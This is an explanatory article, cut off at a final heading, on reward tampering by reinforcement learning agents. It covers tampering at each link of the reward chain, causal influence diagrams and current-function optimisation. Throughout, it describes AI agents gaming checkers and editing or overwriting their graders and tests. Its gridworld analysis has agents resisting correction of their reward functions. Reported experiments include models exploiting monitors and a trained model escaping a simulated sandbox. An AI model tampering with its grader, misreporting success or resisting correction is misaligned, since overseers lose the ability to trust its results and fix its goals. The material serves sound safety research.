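# The ways a reinforcement learning agent can tamper with its reward

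## How an agent gets its reward and where the process can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting in an environment such as a board game, a factory or a computer's file system. As the agent acts, it receives numerical rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The designers of a chess agent, for example, can reward it for winning and let it learn which moves to make, without having to specify them.

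A reinforcement learning agent gets its reward from a reward process, some combination of sensors, programs and people that turns what happens in the world into a number. This process is usually part of the same world in which the agent acts, so an agent that can interfere with it may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. Researchers call such interference reward tampering. An older term, wireheading, sometimes means any reward tampering and sometimes only the crudest kind, in which the agent sets the number directly.

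### From the state of the world to a number

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The next state depends only on Sₜ, Aₜ and chance. Each state brings a reward Rₜ, and a standard agent acts to maximise the expected sum R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ over an episode of m steps. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

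In this model the reward depends directly on the state. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) points out that in the real world the reward always depends on some observation of the state, and observations can be wrong.

The designers of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, want clean floors. The state is the condition of the whole house, including where the dirt lies. The robot's sensor is a camera, and the image it takes of the floor in front of it is the observation. The reward function is a program that takes this image and returns a number, the reward signal, such as minus one for each piece of dirt in view. The signal passes through memory or a wire to the learner, the algorithm that makes the robot's recent actions more or less likely depending on how much reward followed them.

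The designers intend the robot to influence this chain only at its start, by picking up dirt so that the number rises. But the robot can also affect later links. It can point the camera at a clean bit of floor, and a more capable robot might edit the program or the memory. Everitt and Hutter prove that any history in which every reward is the maximum is optimal for an ideal agent that maximises the sum of the rewards it receives, whatever corruption produced that history. Corrupting a single link is therefore enough if it keeps every reward at the maximum.

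A hand-written reward function works poorly for tasks where success is easier to recognise than to define, such as giving a helpful answer. For these tasks, developers train the reward function on human feedback, and the result is called a reward model. A person watches or reads some of what the agent did and records a judgement as a rating, a preference between two attempts or a demonstration. A training algorithm then fits the reward model to these records, which are called the feedback data. The reward model takes the hand-written function's place in the original chain and turns each observation into a number. The original links all remain, but the reward now also depends on what the person sees, how they judge it and what ends up in the data. The advantage is that designers can keep correcting the reward function while the agent is at work.

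The table gives an example of tampering at each link. Everitt and Hutter made up nearly all the examples for illustration.

| Link | What an agent might do there | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Short-circuit the cameras of a surveillance system that earns reward for low crime | Input tampering, in its physical form |
| Observation | Pass stored pictures of a clean floor to the reward function | Input tampering |
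| Reward function | Write its own software update, which always returns the maximum | Reward-function tampering |
| Reward signal | Find the variable in memory that holds the reward and raise it | Reward-function tampering |
| What the human sees | Insert flattering stories into the supervisor's news feed | Feedback tampering |
| The human's judgement | Supply the supervisor with a drug that makes people approve of anything | Feedback tampering |
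| Feedback data | Fill in a city's online preference form on the residents' behalf | Feedback tampering |
| Reward model | Swap the trained model for one that always returns the maximum | Reward-function tampering |

Other authors draw some of these boundaries differently. For example, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) counts corrupted feedback as tampering with the reward function, since the feedback determines what the function becomes.

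### Intended and observed reward

Identifying a fault in a reward requires comparing the reward the agent receives with the one the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues write the reward function as R(Sₜ; Θ), where Θ stands for the settings that determine the function. The observed reward, which the agent receives at step t, is R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ is the settings in place at that step. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ⋆), where Θ⋆ is the settings that would make the reward reflect the task the designers want done. If the reward function takes an observation as input, a false observation can also make the observed reward wrong, even when the settings are right.

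The agent receives only the observed reward. Designers usually can't compute the intended reward, or they would have used it from the start. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) built a task in which they could measure both. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A small language model had to rewrite a string of digits according to given rules. The checker compared only the last two digits with the right answer, and every prompt included a hint that was right in its last two digits but wrong before them. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the checker accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2 per cent of the answers were correct.

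The figures measure how far the two rewards can diverge while the observed one looks excellent. They don't show how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers had planted the hint and had put wrong answers of this kind among the model's earlier training examples. Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the gap from the training record (prompts, answers, verdicts) alone, because the record would have the same distribution if every accepted answer had been right. Finding the errors requires another source of information about correctness, such as an audit of a sample of answers.

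### Gaming and tampering

The digit-rewriting model gamed its checker by producing answers that the checker passed by mistake. Gaming means getting unintended reward from a flaw in the reward function while leaving the reward process intact, whereas tampering means improperly changing that process.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of gaming, which involved an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that the score would still reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the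 wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The boat in CoastRunners earned points by going in a loop, without tampering with the score counter. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, traces the fault to reward shaping, the practice of giving some reward on the way to a goal so that the agent learns faster. These extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that every state has a value and the agent's extra reward for moving between states is the change in value, so a loop back to the starting point earns no extra reward overall.

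A decade later, the same thing happens with language models and automatic checkers. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that describe several trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The task is to state the rule behind the labels, for instance that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. A simple checker tests only whether an answer gives each listed train its right label. Models trained with RLVR, including OpenAI's GPT-5, often gave up on finding a rule and listed the labels instead (train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound, and so on). GPT-5 also produced a disguised version, phrased as a general rule but naming individual cars.

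To catch these answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and checked each answer again. An answer that states a real rule still passes after the renaming, but one that lists names fails. By this test, the models without RLVR training produced no shortcuts, while GPT-5-mini produced 0 at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of puzzles and 458 in the ten harder ones. The models with and without RLVR training differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't establish whether the training caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model that differed only in the checker. With the simple checker, a gap opened midway through training between the reward the model received and the reward it would have received under the renaming test, and the gap kept widening.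 With the renaming test as the checker, the gap stayed near zero. All of these results come from one kind of puzzle, and it is unknown how far they apply to other reasoning tasks.

A better reward function fixed the problem there, and that is the natural remedy for gaming. It is a much weaker remedy for tampering, because an agent that can overwrite a bad reward function can overwrite a good one. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues wrote that existing agents mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. In 2026, Helff and colleagues cited several reports of language models overwriting the tests meant to grade their code or patching the function that scores them. The two categories can overlap. Everitt and colleagues also treat input tampering as a kind of gaming, because a reward function that receives false information works as written but still gives the wrong reward.

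### The rocks-and-diamonds world

Much of the theory of reward tampering uses one small example, which Everitt and colleagues develop through their paper. It is a gridworld, a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Rocks and diamonds lie on some of the cells, and the agent pushes one by walking towards it from the cell next to it. Part of the board is a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks, and the reward at each step is

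Rₜ = (number of diamonds in the goal area) − (number of rocks in the goal area).

Because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards over time, it does best by getting a diamond into the goal area quickly and then leaving the area alone. Suppose an episode has ten steps, the goal area starts empty, and the agent gets one diamond into it by step 4. The agent then collects a reward of 1 at each step from 4 to 10, for a total of 7. If it then pushes a rock in at step 6, the reward drops to 0 from that step on, and the total is 2.

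In this basic version, the observed reward equals the intended reward at every step, and the agent can't make them differ because it can only move objects. Later versions of the board add cells that alter the reward function or the agent's observations, and the same agent behaves very differently in them.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these worlds with causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what. A square node is a decision of the agent, a diamond-shaped node is a reward, and a round node is anything else that matters, such as a state. A solid arrow from one node to another means the first may causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. The arrows never form a loop.

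In the diagram for the plain rocks-and-diamonds world, arrows run from the first action A₁ to the next state S₂, and from S₂ to the reward R₂. Arrows also run from S₂ and the second action A₂ to S₃, and from S₃ to the reward R₃. Dotted arrows run from S₁ to A₁ and from S₂ to A₂ because the agent sees the current state before it acts.

The diagrams make it easy to see which nodes an agent could gain from influencing. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises its observed reward. The arrows represent causation, so influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from one of the agent's actions to a reward.

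*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) states this as a theorem for diagrams with a single decision, which can stand for the choice of a whole policy. Let U be the agent's total reward, and let U(X←d) be the total reward if the node X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some decision d for which the expected values of U(X←d) and U differ, given what the agent observes. In other words, it would matter to the reward if the agent could choose its effect on X separately from its other effects.

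If no directed path runs from the decision through X to a reward, then either the decision cannot affect X, so X has the same value in the imagined case as in the real one, or X cannot affect the reward. In both cases the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, the paper shows that whenever such a path exists, some choice of probabilities and rewards that fits the diagram produces an incentive.

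The converse establishes only that the incentive exists in some world with these arrows, which may not be the world being modeled. An arrow from X to Y allows Y to depend on X, but Y's actual probabilities may be the same whatever the value of X. A diagram can therefore rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one is present.

For example, the posts a content recommender chooses shift a user's opinions, which affect how much the user clicks, and the recommender is rewarded for clicks. The shifted opinions lie on a path from decision to reward, so the recommender may have an incentive to manipulate them. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow in the diagram leads from the decision to them, so the recommender can have no incentive to manipulate them. The designers could instead reward the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's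 original preferences. That removes the path through the shifted opinions, provided the model predicts what the user would have clicked without being manipulated.

A second rule covers nodes that affect the reward only through the agent's later actions. Such a node can only inform those actions, so the agent's only possible instrumental goal for it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe the lens of a camera it uses to steer. If the reward function also uses the camera's image, the image can affect the reward without going through the robot's actions, and the rule no longer applies.

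The conclusions depend on the diagram's arrows being correct, so whoever draws it has to know the causal relationships. Many of these follow from how the agent is built, but omitting an arrow can hide an incentive. The diagrams also don't measure how strong an incentive is, and they are poorly suited to causal relationships that change over time.

In the basic rocks-and-diamonds diagram, every path from an action to a reward goes through the states, as the designers intend. No arrow leads from an action to the reward function, so the diagram rules out tampering with it. If the reward function is on a computer that the agent can reach, the diagram needs that arrow. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter colour the paths through the state green and those through the reward function red. A red path only makes tampering a possible instrumental goal.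 If the reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, the agent would gain nothing by changing it.

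## Changing the reward signal or the reward function

An agent that can reach the computer that calculates its reward can overwrite the reward signal or rewrite the reward function. Everitt and Hutter treat these separately because their effects last for different lengths of time. Overwriting the signal changes the reward for only one step, because the function calculates a new reward at the next step, but a rewritten function can change the reward at every later step until someone repairs it.

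Suppose an episode has ten steps, no reward can exceed 1, and the agent would otherwise earn nothing. If the agent overwrites the reward signal at step 4, it gains 1. If it instead replaces the reward function at step 4 with one that always returns 1, it gains 7. To gain as much by attacking the signal, the agent has to overwrite it at each of those seven steps or stop everything else from writing to it.

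Everitt and Hutter describe a hypothetical automated system administrator that monitors a computer's memory, storage and network, blocks attacks and installs patches. Its reward function scores the system's performance and integrity. While inspecting a suspicious process, the program finds a variable in memory that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. By changing the variable, it can raise its reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts encrypting the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the reward again.

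The program needs no unusual access for any of this, since a system administrator's job includes reading memory and changing files. Changing one variable does little harm. Most of the damage comes from defending the reward, because encrypting the system makes it useless to its owners.

An agent may not need access to files to tamper with its reward. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable agent could use such a bug to set its score directly.

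### A reward function with settings the agent can change

The observed reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ) depends on the reward function's settings, which never change in an ordinary Markov decision process. To model tampering, Everitt and colleagues let them change from step to step, with probabilities

P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ⋆, Sₜ, Aₜ).

The next settings depend on the current settings, the state and the agent's action, because the agent may be able to alter the settings. They also depend on the intended settings Θ⋆, because a user who knows the task can correct the current ones.

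A change in the settings is therefore not always tampering. The designers expect the actual reward function to come to match the intended one under certain conditions, for instance that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not dodge corrections. The agent tampers if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. An ordinary Markov decision process does not include these conditions, so an observer who sees only its states, actions and rewards can't tell whether a given action was tampering.

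The rocks-and-diamonds world has a version with changeable settings. The board holds one diamond and two rocks, all outside the goal area at the start, and the observed reward is

Rₜ = Θdiamond,ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θrock,ₜ × (rocks in the goal area).

Each of the two parameters is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile on the board. When the agent steps on a parameter's tile, that parameter changes sign. Stepping on the user's tile sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The parameters start out reversed, so the function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The designers assume that the agent will step on the user's tile and avoid the parameter tiles.

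The table works out four behaviours. The rewards are those the agent gets at each step once everything is in place.

| Behaviour | Θdiamond | Θrock | In the goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task with the function still wrong | −1 | +1 | 1 diamond | −1 | 1 |
| Tampers by flipping the diamond parameter | +1 | +1 | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| Guards the wrong function by avoiding the user | −1 | +1 | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
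| Accepts the user's correction | +1 | −1 | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

A standard agent, which maximises observed reward, will flip the diamond parameter and push in everything it can if the episode leaves enough time for the detour. The user's correction wouldn't prevent this, because after visiting the user, the agent could step once on the rock tile and return both parameters to +1.

Here, protecting the wrong reward function does more harm than tampering with it. The tampering agent collects the diamond along with the rocks, while an agent that only protects the function it was given collects just rocks. This difference matters for the main remedy.

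### Judging the future by the present function

The remedy, current-function optimisation, changes which reward function the agent uses to compare plans. Everitt and colleagues trace it to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and its utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does. It changes its code only after proving that the change is useful. The proof uses the current utility function, so the program can't use a more generous function's high scores to justify installing it.

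Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) collects several other statements of the same idea. In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems will tend to preserve their goals. He gave the example of a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. The machine keeps this count in memory and could increase it directly. But if its internal model represents "winning" correctly, the model predicts that the machine will win fewer games if it spends its time changing the count, so the plan scores badly. In 2011, Daniel Dewey made the same argument about agents that score their whole history of interaction with the world. Such an agent could modify its future utility function, but the change is unlikely to score well under its current utility function, which it uses to choose its actions.

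Everitt and colleagues write this as a change to the agent's objective. At step k, a standard agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-function agent instead maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only the subscript on Θ differs. The agent predicts the states that each policy would lead to, scores them with its current settings, and takes the first action of the best policy. At the next step it does the same with whatever settings it then has. Its action at step k comes too late to affect Θₖ, and the later settings do not appear in the sum. The later reward signals do not appear either, so the system administrator would gain nothing by overwriting its variable.

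On the board, a standard agent earns 3 per step by flipping the diamond tile and pushing in all three objects. A current-function agent scores the same plan with the original settings, which give −1 for the diamond and +2 for the rocks, a total of 1. It can get 2 by pushing in only the rocks, so it has no reason to visit the tile.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved a general version. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with the constant 1. They compare three ways in which the agent could evaluate this command:

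- A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Replacing the function is optimal for it, because every later moment then scores the maximum.
- An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function and assumes that its present policy will stay in charge. The command makes no difference to the value it calculates, so it may issue the command or not, and it may damage itself by accident.
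- A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts that a changed function will lead to changed actions. It turns the command down, because its successor would have no reason to play good chess.

The theorem about realistic agents is that, if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later switches to will also be optimal by the original utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. If the agent switched to a policy that would act worse, by the original function, after some possible observation, then switching would have had a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so an optimal agent would not have switched.

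Hibbard proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent will not choose to modify its utility function if it modifies itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues later dropped this condition. Their agent can break ties in any way, and its modifications are still harmless as measured by the original function.

The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself. The chess agent could still reprogram the chessboard to display victories, which would feed it false information without changing its utility function. The theorem also defines success by the original utility function, so it doesn't protect against errors in that function.

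Current-function optimisation also needs an agent that can predict a future state and score it as separate steps. Many practical agents are model-free, which means they learn directly how much reward to expect from each action and keep no explicit model of the world. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter saw no way to separate prediction from scoring in such agents.

### Protecting the function or accepting correction

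A current-function agent can work against its own earlier actions. It may push rocks into the goal area for several steps, receive a correction, and then start clearing them out to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency, and they distinguish agents that take it into account when planning from agents that don't.

A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that a different reward function will lead it to act differently. The 2016 paper called this the realistic agent. It has an instrumental goal to keep its current reward function, because its later actions will then serve that function. On the board, it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and collects rocks, for an intended reward of −2.

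A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its current reward function will control all its later actions, even though this may be false. The idea comes from Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's work on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the causal influence diagram for this agent, no path leads from its action through the later reward functions to the reward it is maximising, so it has no reason to change the function or to protect it.

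The TI-ignoring agent first heads for the rocks. The user's tile is directly below its starting position and there is a wall to its right, so the shortest route goes over the user. Once the agent has crossed the user's tile, the reward function is correct, and from the next step on the agent plans for the diamond. Its intended reward is 1.

This good result depends on where the user is. The agent receives the correction because the user's tile is on its route and it has no reason to avoid the tile, not because it is seeking a correction. If the user's tile were in a far corner, the agent would fill the goal area with rocks and never receive the correction. If a parameter tile were on its shortest route, it would flip the parameter regardless of the consequences. In 2016 Everitt, Filan and colleagues listed such indifference as a fault, because an indifferent agent may damage itself. It became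 a design option once researchers aimed to let users correct a reward function that might be wrong.

The choice between the two kinds therefore depends on which danger is greater. A TI-considering agent will guard its reward function against hackers and avoid corrupting it while improving its own code, but it will also resist its designers when they try to fix a mistake in the function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues add that if the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns about human preferences, a realistic agent has a reason to turn off the learning. It may also stop exploring, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

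TI-ignoring agents accept corrections, but Everitt and Hutter point out that if such an agent has built helper programs to pursue its goal, correcting the agent's reward function may not correct theirs. The agent also ignores how better hardware or software would improve its later decisions, so it will not work to improve itself.

An agent that plans for changes to its reward function can still have reason to tamper with it, unless it evaluates the future with its current function. Everitt and Hutter consider a standard agent that predicts perfectly how a new reward function would change its behaviour. It aims to maximise the sum of the rewards it receives, whatever produces them, so it would resist changes to that aim but accept a function that gives higher rewards.

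Developers may end up with a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without having chosen either. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which evaluates actions by what the agent goes on to do, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which evaluates them as if the best available action will follow, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

### Three assumptions

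These results hold only if certain arrows are missing from the causal influence diagram. Everitt and colleagues state these conditions as three assumptions about the reward function.

**The reward function is private**, meaning its settings don't directly affect the state of the world. This condition fails if others can read the settings. For example, if a trading partner deals only with agents whose reward functions favor cooperation, an agent could score higher on its current function by replacing it with a cooperative one that the partner can read.

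**The function is uninformative.** The agent cannot learn anything from the function's settings about how the world will change. Otherwise, it might break the function to learn from the user's response. For example, if the user responds with settings that heavily penalise entering one corridor, the agent learns that the corridor is probably dangerous. Only TI-considering agents need this assumption, because a TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would never observe the later settings.

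The reward function is state-based, meaning that its score for a future step depends only on the state at that step, regardless of which reward function will be in place then. A function that added a bonus for having received a recent update would break this assumption and give the agent a reason to cause updates.

The last assumption also rules out the seemingly simpler remedy of penalising the agent for any change to itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues argue that their theorem makes this penalty unnecessary. The penalty would also block useful changes, such as a rewrite that speeds up the agent's computations while leaving its behaviour essentially the same, and it may be hard to write a rule that permits those changes and no others.

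Everitt and colleagues accept that many real settings will not fully satisfy the assumptions, and they recommend judging case by case how much a violation matters. Privacy looks hardest to guarantee for a deployed system, because its developers will normally want to inspect the reward function and will act on what they find.

### The objection that an agent will sooner or later make a mistake

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that any of this would work in practice. He accepts that a rational agent should adopt only changes that score well by its present values, but argues that it can't be certain what a change will do, because the world is too complex to compute in advance. At best, its predictions will be right with high probability.

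Yampolskiy argues that even if an agent judged the consequences of changing its reward function with 99 per cent accuracy, which would be superhuman, one in a hundred of its self-modification decisions would lead to an unsafe change. He concludes that a superintelligent machine, which will make trillions of decisions per second, will "go astray as soon as it is turned on".

In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not now want anyone to die. Yampolskiy objects that the thought experiment assumes Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does. In real life, an agent has to work out what a pill does, and will sometimes get it wrong.

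If the errors are independent, the arithmetic is right. The chance of no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, after 100 decisions and below 1 per cent after 500. But the argument depends on more than this arithmetic.

This argument treats every decision the machine makes as a decision about self-modification, but a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second may rarely or never consider changing its reward function. It also assumes that every wrong decision leads to an unsafe change, but some wrong decisions will be refusals of a harmless change, and the agent then only misses an improvement. An agent can refuse a change whose effects it doesn't know, as Gandhi could refuse an unlabelled pill. If it adopts a change only when the evidence for it is overwhelming, it could accept far fewer than one bad change in a hundred. The Gödel machine is the extreme case because it requires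 a proof.

An agent cannot always refuse a change, though, because it can change itself without having considered doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. Caution about proposed changes does not prevent such accidents, and Yampolskiy's point about a world too complex to predict still applies to them.

The argument also depends on what kind of error the agent makes. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) analysed this mathematically in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, using the 2016 model without its requirement that the agent be perfect. Their agents receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discount the future by a factor γ, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. An agent can collect at most 1/(1 − γ) in total discounted reward, which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

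They first considered an agent that doesn't always choose the best action but starts out with a total expected value within ε of the best possible. After t steps of possible self-modification, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

ε / γᵗ⁻¹,

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). This grows exponentially with t. The reason is that a loss of δ at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that is nearly optimal at the start can still choose a successor that will do terribly much later. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 1, which is one per cent of the maximum, the agent may have lost everything by about step 460. If γ is 0.9 and ε is again one per cent of the maximum, this takes about 45 steps.

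Tětek and colleagues found no such growth when the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong knowledge. If its utility function is off by at most ε, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ). A similar fixed limit applies if its predictions about the world are off. But these limits can be very high. If γ is 0.99 and the predicted probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 99.5 out of 100, and the true worst case is at least half of that. Such an agent may perform badly from the start, but being able to modify itself does not make its worst case worse.

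The agents in this model always know which policy they are switching to, so their harmless prediction errors concern only the outside world. Yampolskiy's 99 per cent is also about prediction, but it does not belong with these errors. An agent that is wrong about what a change will do to itself will sometimes pick a bad successor when a better choice was available, and errors of this kind can compound.

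The objection therefore holds only in a weaker form. Small errors can add up to a complete loss of the original goal, but how long this takes depends on the size of the errors and how heavily the agent discounts the future. These are also worst cases. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human can correct it, and they don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way.

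If a TI-ignoring agent adopts a bad reward function by mistake, its designers can restore the old one. But a TI-considering agent that makes the same mistake will defend the bad function as firmly as it defended the good one. Yampolskiy's objection is strongest against the kind of agent that Omohundro and Dewey had in mind.

Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understood its own design might conclude that its real aim was to fulfil goals in general, and then switch to an easier goal. This describes a hedonistic agent. A current-function agent gives a plan no credit for fulfilling a different goal, and Yampolskiy does not explain why such an agent would score plans differently once it understood its design.

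### A test with learning agents

Until recently, current-function optimisation existed only in theory. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a working version for ordinary learning agents, which have to estimate everything from experience and so make the kind of errors Yampolskiy had in mind.

One method treats each new piece of experience (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) as a possible modification of the agent. When the reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned reward model predicts, the program trains two copies of the agent for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the original agent's current reward estimates. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores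 lower, the program discards the experience.

One test is a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds world with a switch that raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learning algorithm exploited the flaw in its reward in this environment and the others. In all four gridworlds and all three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each, agents trained with the new method eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

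The agents had a good deal of help. They first had to learn what the task was from experience that contained no tampering. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected this experience on boards without the switch or its equivalent. In the main experiments, the program also used the environment's true rules to simulate the two copies. A system in the real world would have to learn those rules.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's value is never off by more than ε, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. This guarantee covers one comparison at a time, so many small losses could still add up to a large one, and nothing ensures that ε is small.

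The method predicts how a change will affect the agent's later behaviour and evaluates the result using current estimates, so it resembles a TI-considering agent and shares its main drawback. Suppose the designers of the rocks-and-diamonds world decided that they did want rocks, at +10 each. The agent would receive the same experience as if it had pressed the switch, and the method would discard that experience.

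## Language-model agents that alter their graders

An agent in the rocks-and-diamonds world can change its reward function only because the designers put a tile on the board for that purpose, but a language-model agent that writes software may need only permission to edit a file. Such an agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is the software that runs the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and scores and records its work. The part that scores the work is the grader, which can be a set of tests, a script or another language model.

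The grader is often in the same workspace as the files the agent is supposed to edit. Thaman points out in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) that SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, has its test files in a workspace the agent can read. When the task is to improve a machine-learning model, the script that measures the model may be another file in the project. The agent needs permission to read files, edit them and run programs to do its job, and the same permissions let it change the script. It can also read the script, so it doesn't have to infer how its score is computed.

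| File in the workspace | Link of the reward process | Effect of an edit | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests or evaluation script | Reward function | Bad work passes | Reward-function tampering |
| Expected answers | Settings of the reward function | Wrong answers count as right | Reward-function tampering |
| Test inputs | Observation | The grader measures performance on the wrong examples | Input tampering |
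| Results file or log | Reward signal | A false score replaces the calculated one | Reward-function tampering |

An agent that only reads the expected answers and copies them is gaming its reward, not tampering with it. Papers on language models usually call both "reward hacking", and the figures they report often combine the two.

Many of the experiments below test models that have finished training, so the scores aren't used to update them. These experiments show whether a model will alter a grader it can access. During reinforcement learning, a false score would also reinforce the edit that produced it.

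### Tampering that appears during training

In an early experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a curriculum of environments that were increasingly easy to game, starting with ones that rewarded flattery. They then placed the models in a new environment where a model could edit the code that computed its own reward. Some models did so without being trained to, in less than one per cent of trials. Retraining the models not to game the earlier environments did not eliminate the behaviour, nor did training them to be harmless.

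Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed this experiment along with 18 other studies. They accept that it shows models can generalise from simple gaming to tampering, but object that the curriculum was artificial and that ordinary training may never present a model with such a sequence. They rate it as weak evidence that the behaviour would arise naturally. Their review covers studies only up to August 2025, and later experiments directly address this objection.

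*Steering RL Training* describes an experiment with no curriculum and no prompt to cheat. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for solving programming problems, but the model could also overwrite the function that tested its solutions. It learned to do so in every run, within about 80 to 100 training steps, and afterwards exploited the flaw 79 per cent of the time. This figure is much higher than the one from 2024, partly because Denison and colleagues tested whether models would tamper without ever having been rewarded for it, whereas Qwen received a reward each time it tampered successfully. The later experiment shows how quickly reinforcement learning can strengthen the behaviour once a model has found it.

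The researchers also tried to stop this with monitors that flagged suspicious solutions. *Steering RL Training* reports that penalising flagged solutions worked better than leaving them out of the training data. With inaccurate monitors, however, the penalties did more damage to the model's programming ability. In some runs, the model also learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems in the company's own training runs. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both behaviours were attempts to please a grader without altering it. In April Anthropic stopped changing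 its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that a model had exploited in training or that a review had found exploitable, to see how they would affect it. In later simulations, the model was willing to tamper with its reward function and broke out of its simulated sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it was supposed to work. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a research post on the experiment, calls this training a plausible proxy for what might have happened without the company's efforts against reward hacking.

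This partly answers Uuk and colleagues, because the environments came from real training runs rather than a curriculum written for the purpose. But the researchers had picked these environments for their flaws, and a second language model simulated the result of every action in the tests. Several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations.

### Locking the evaluator

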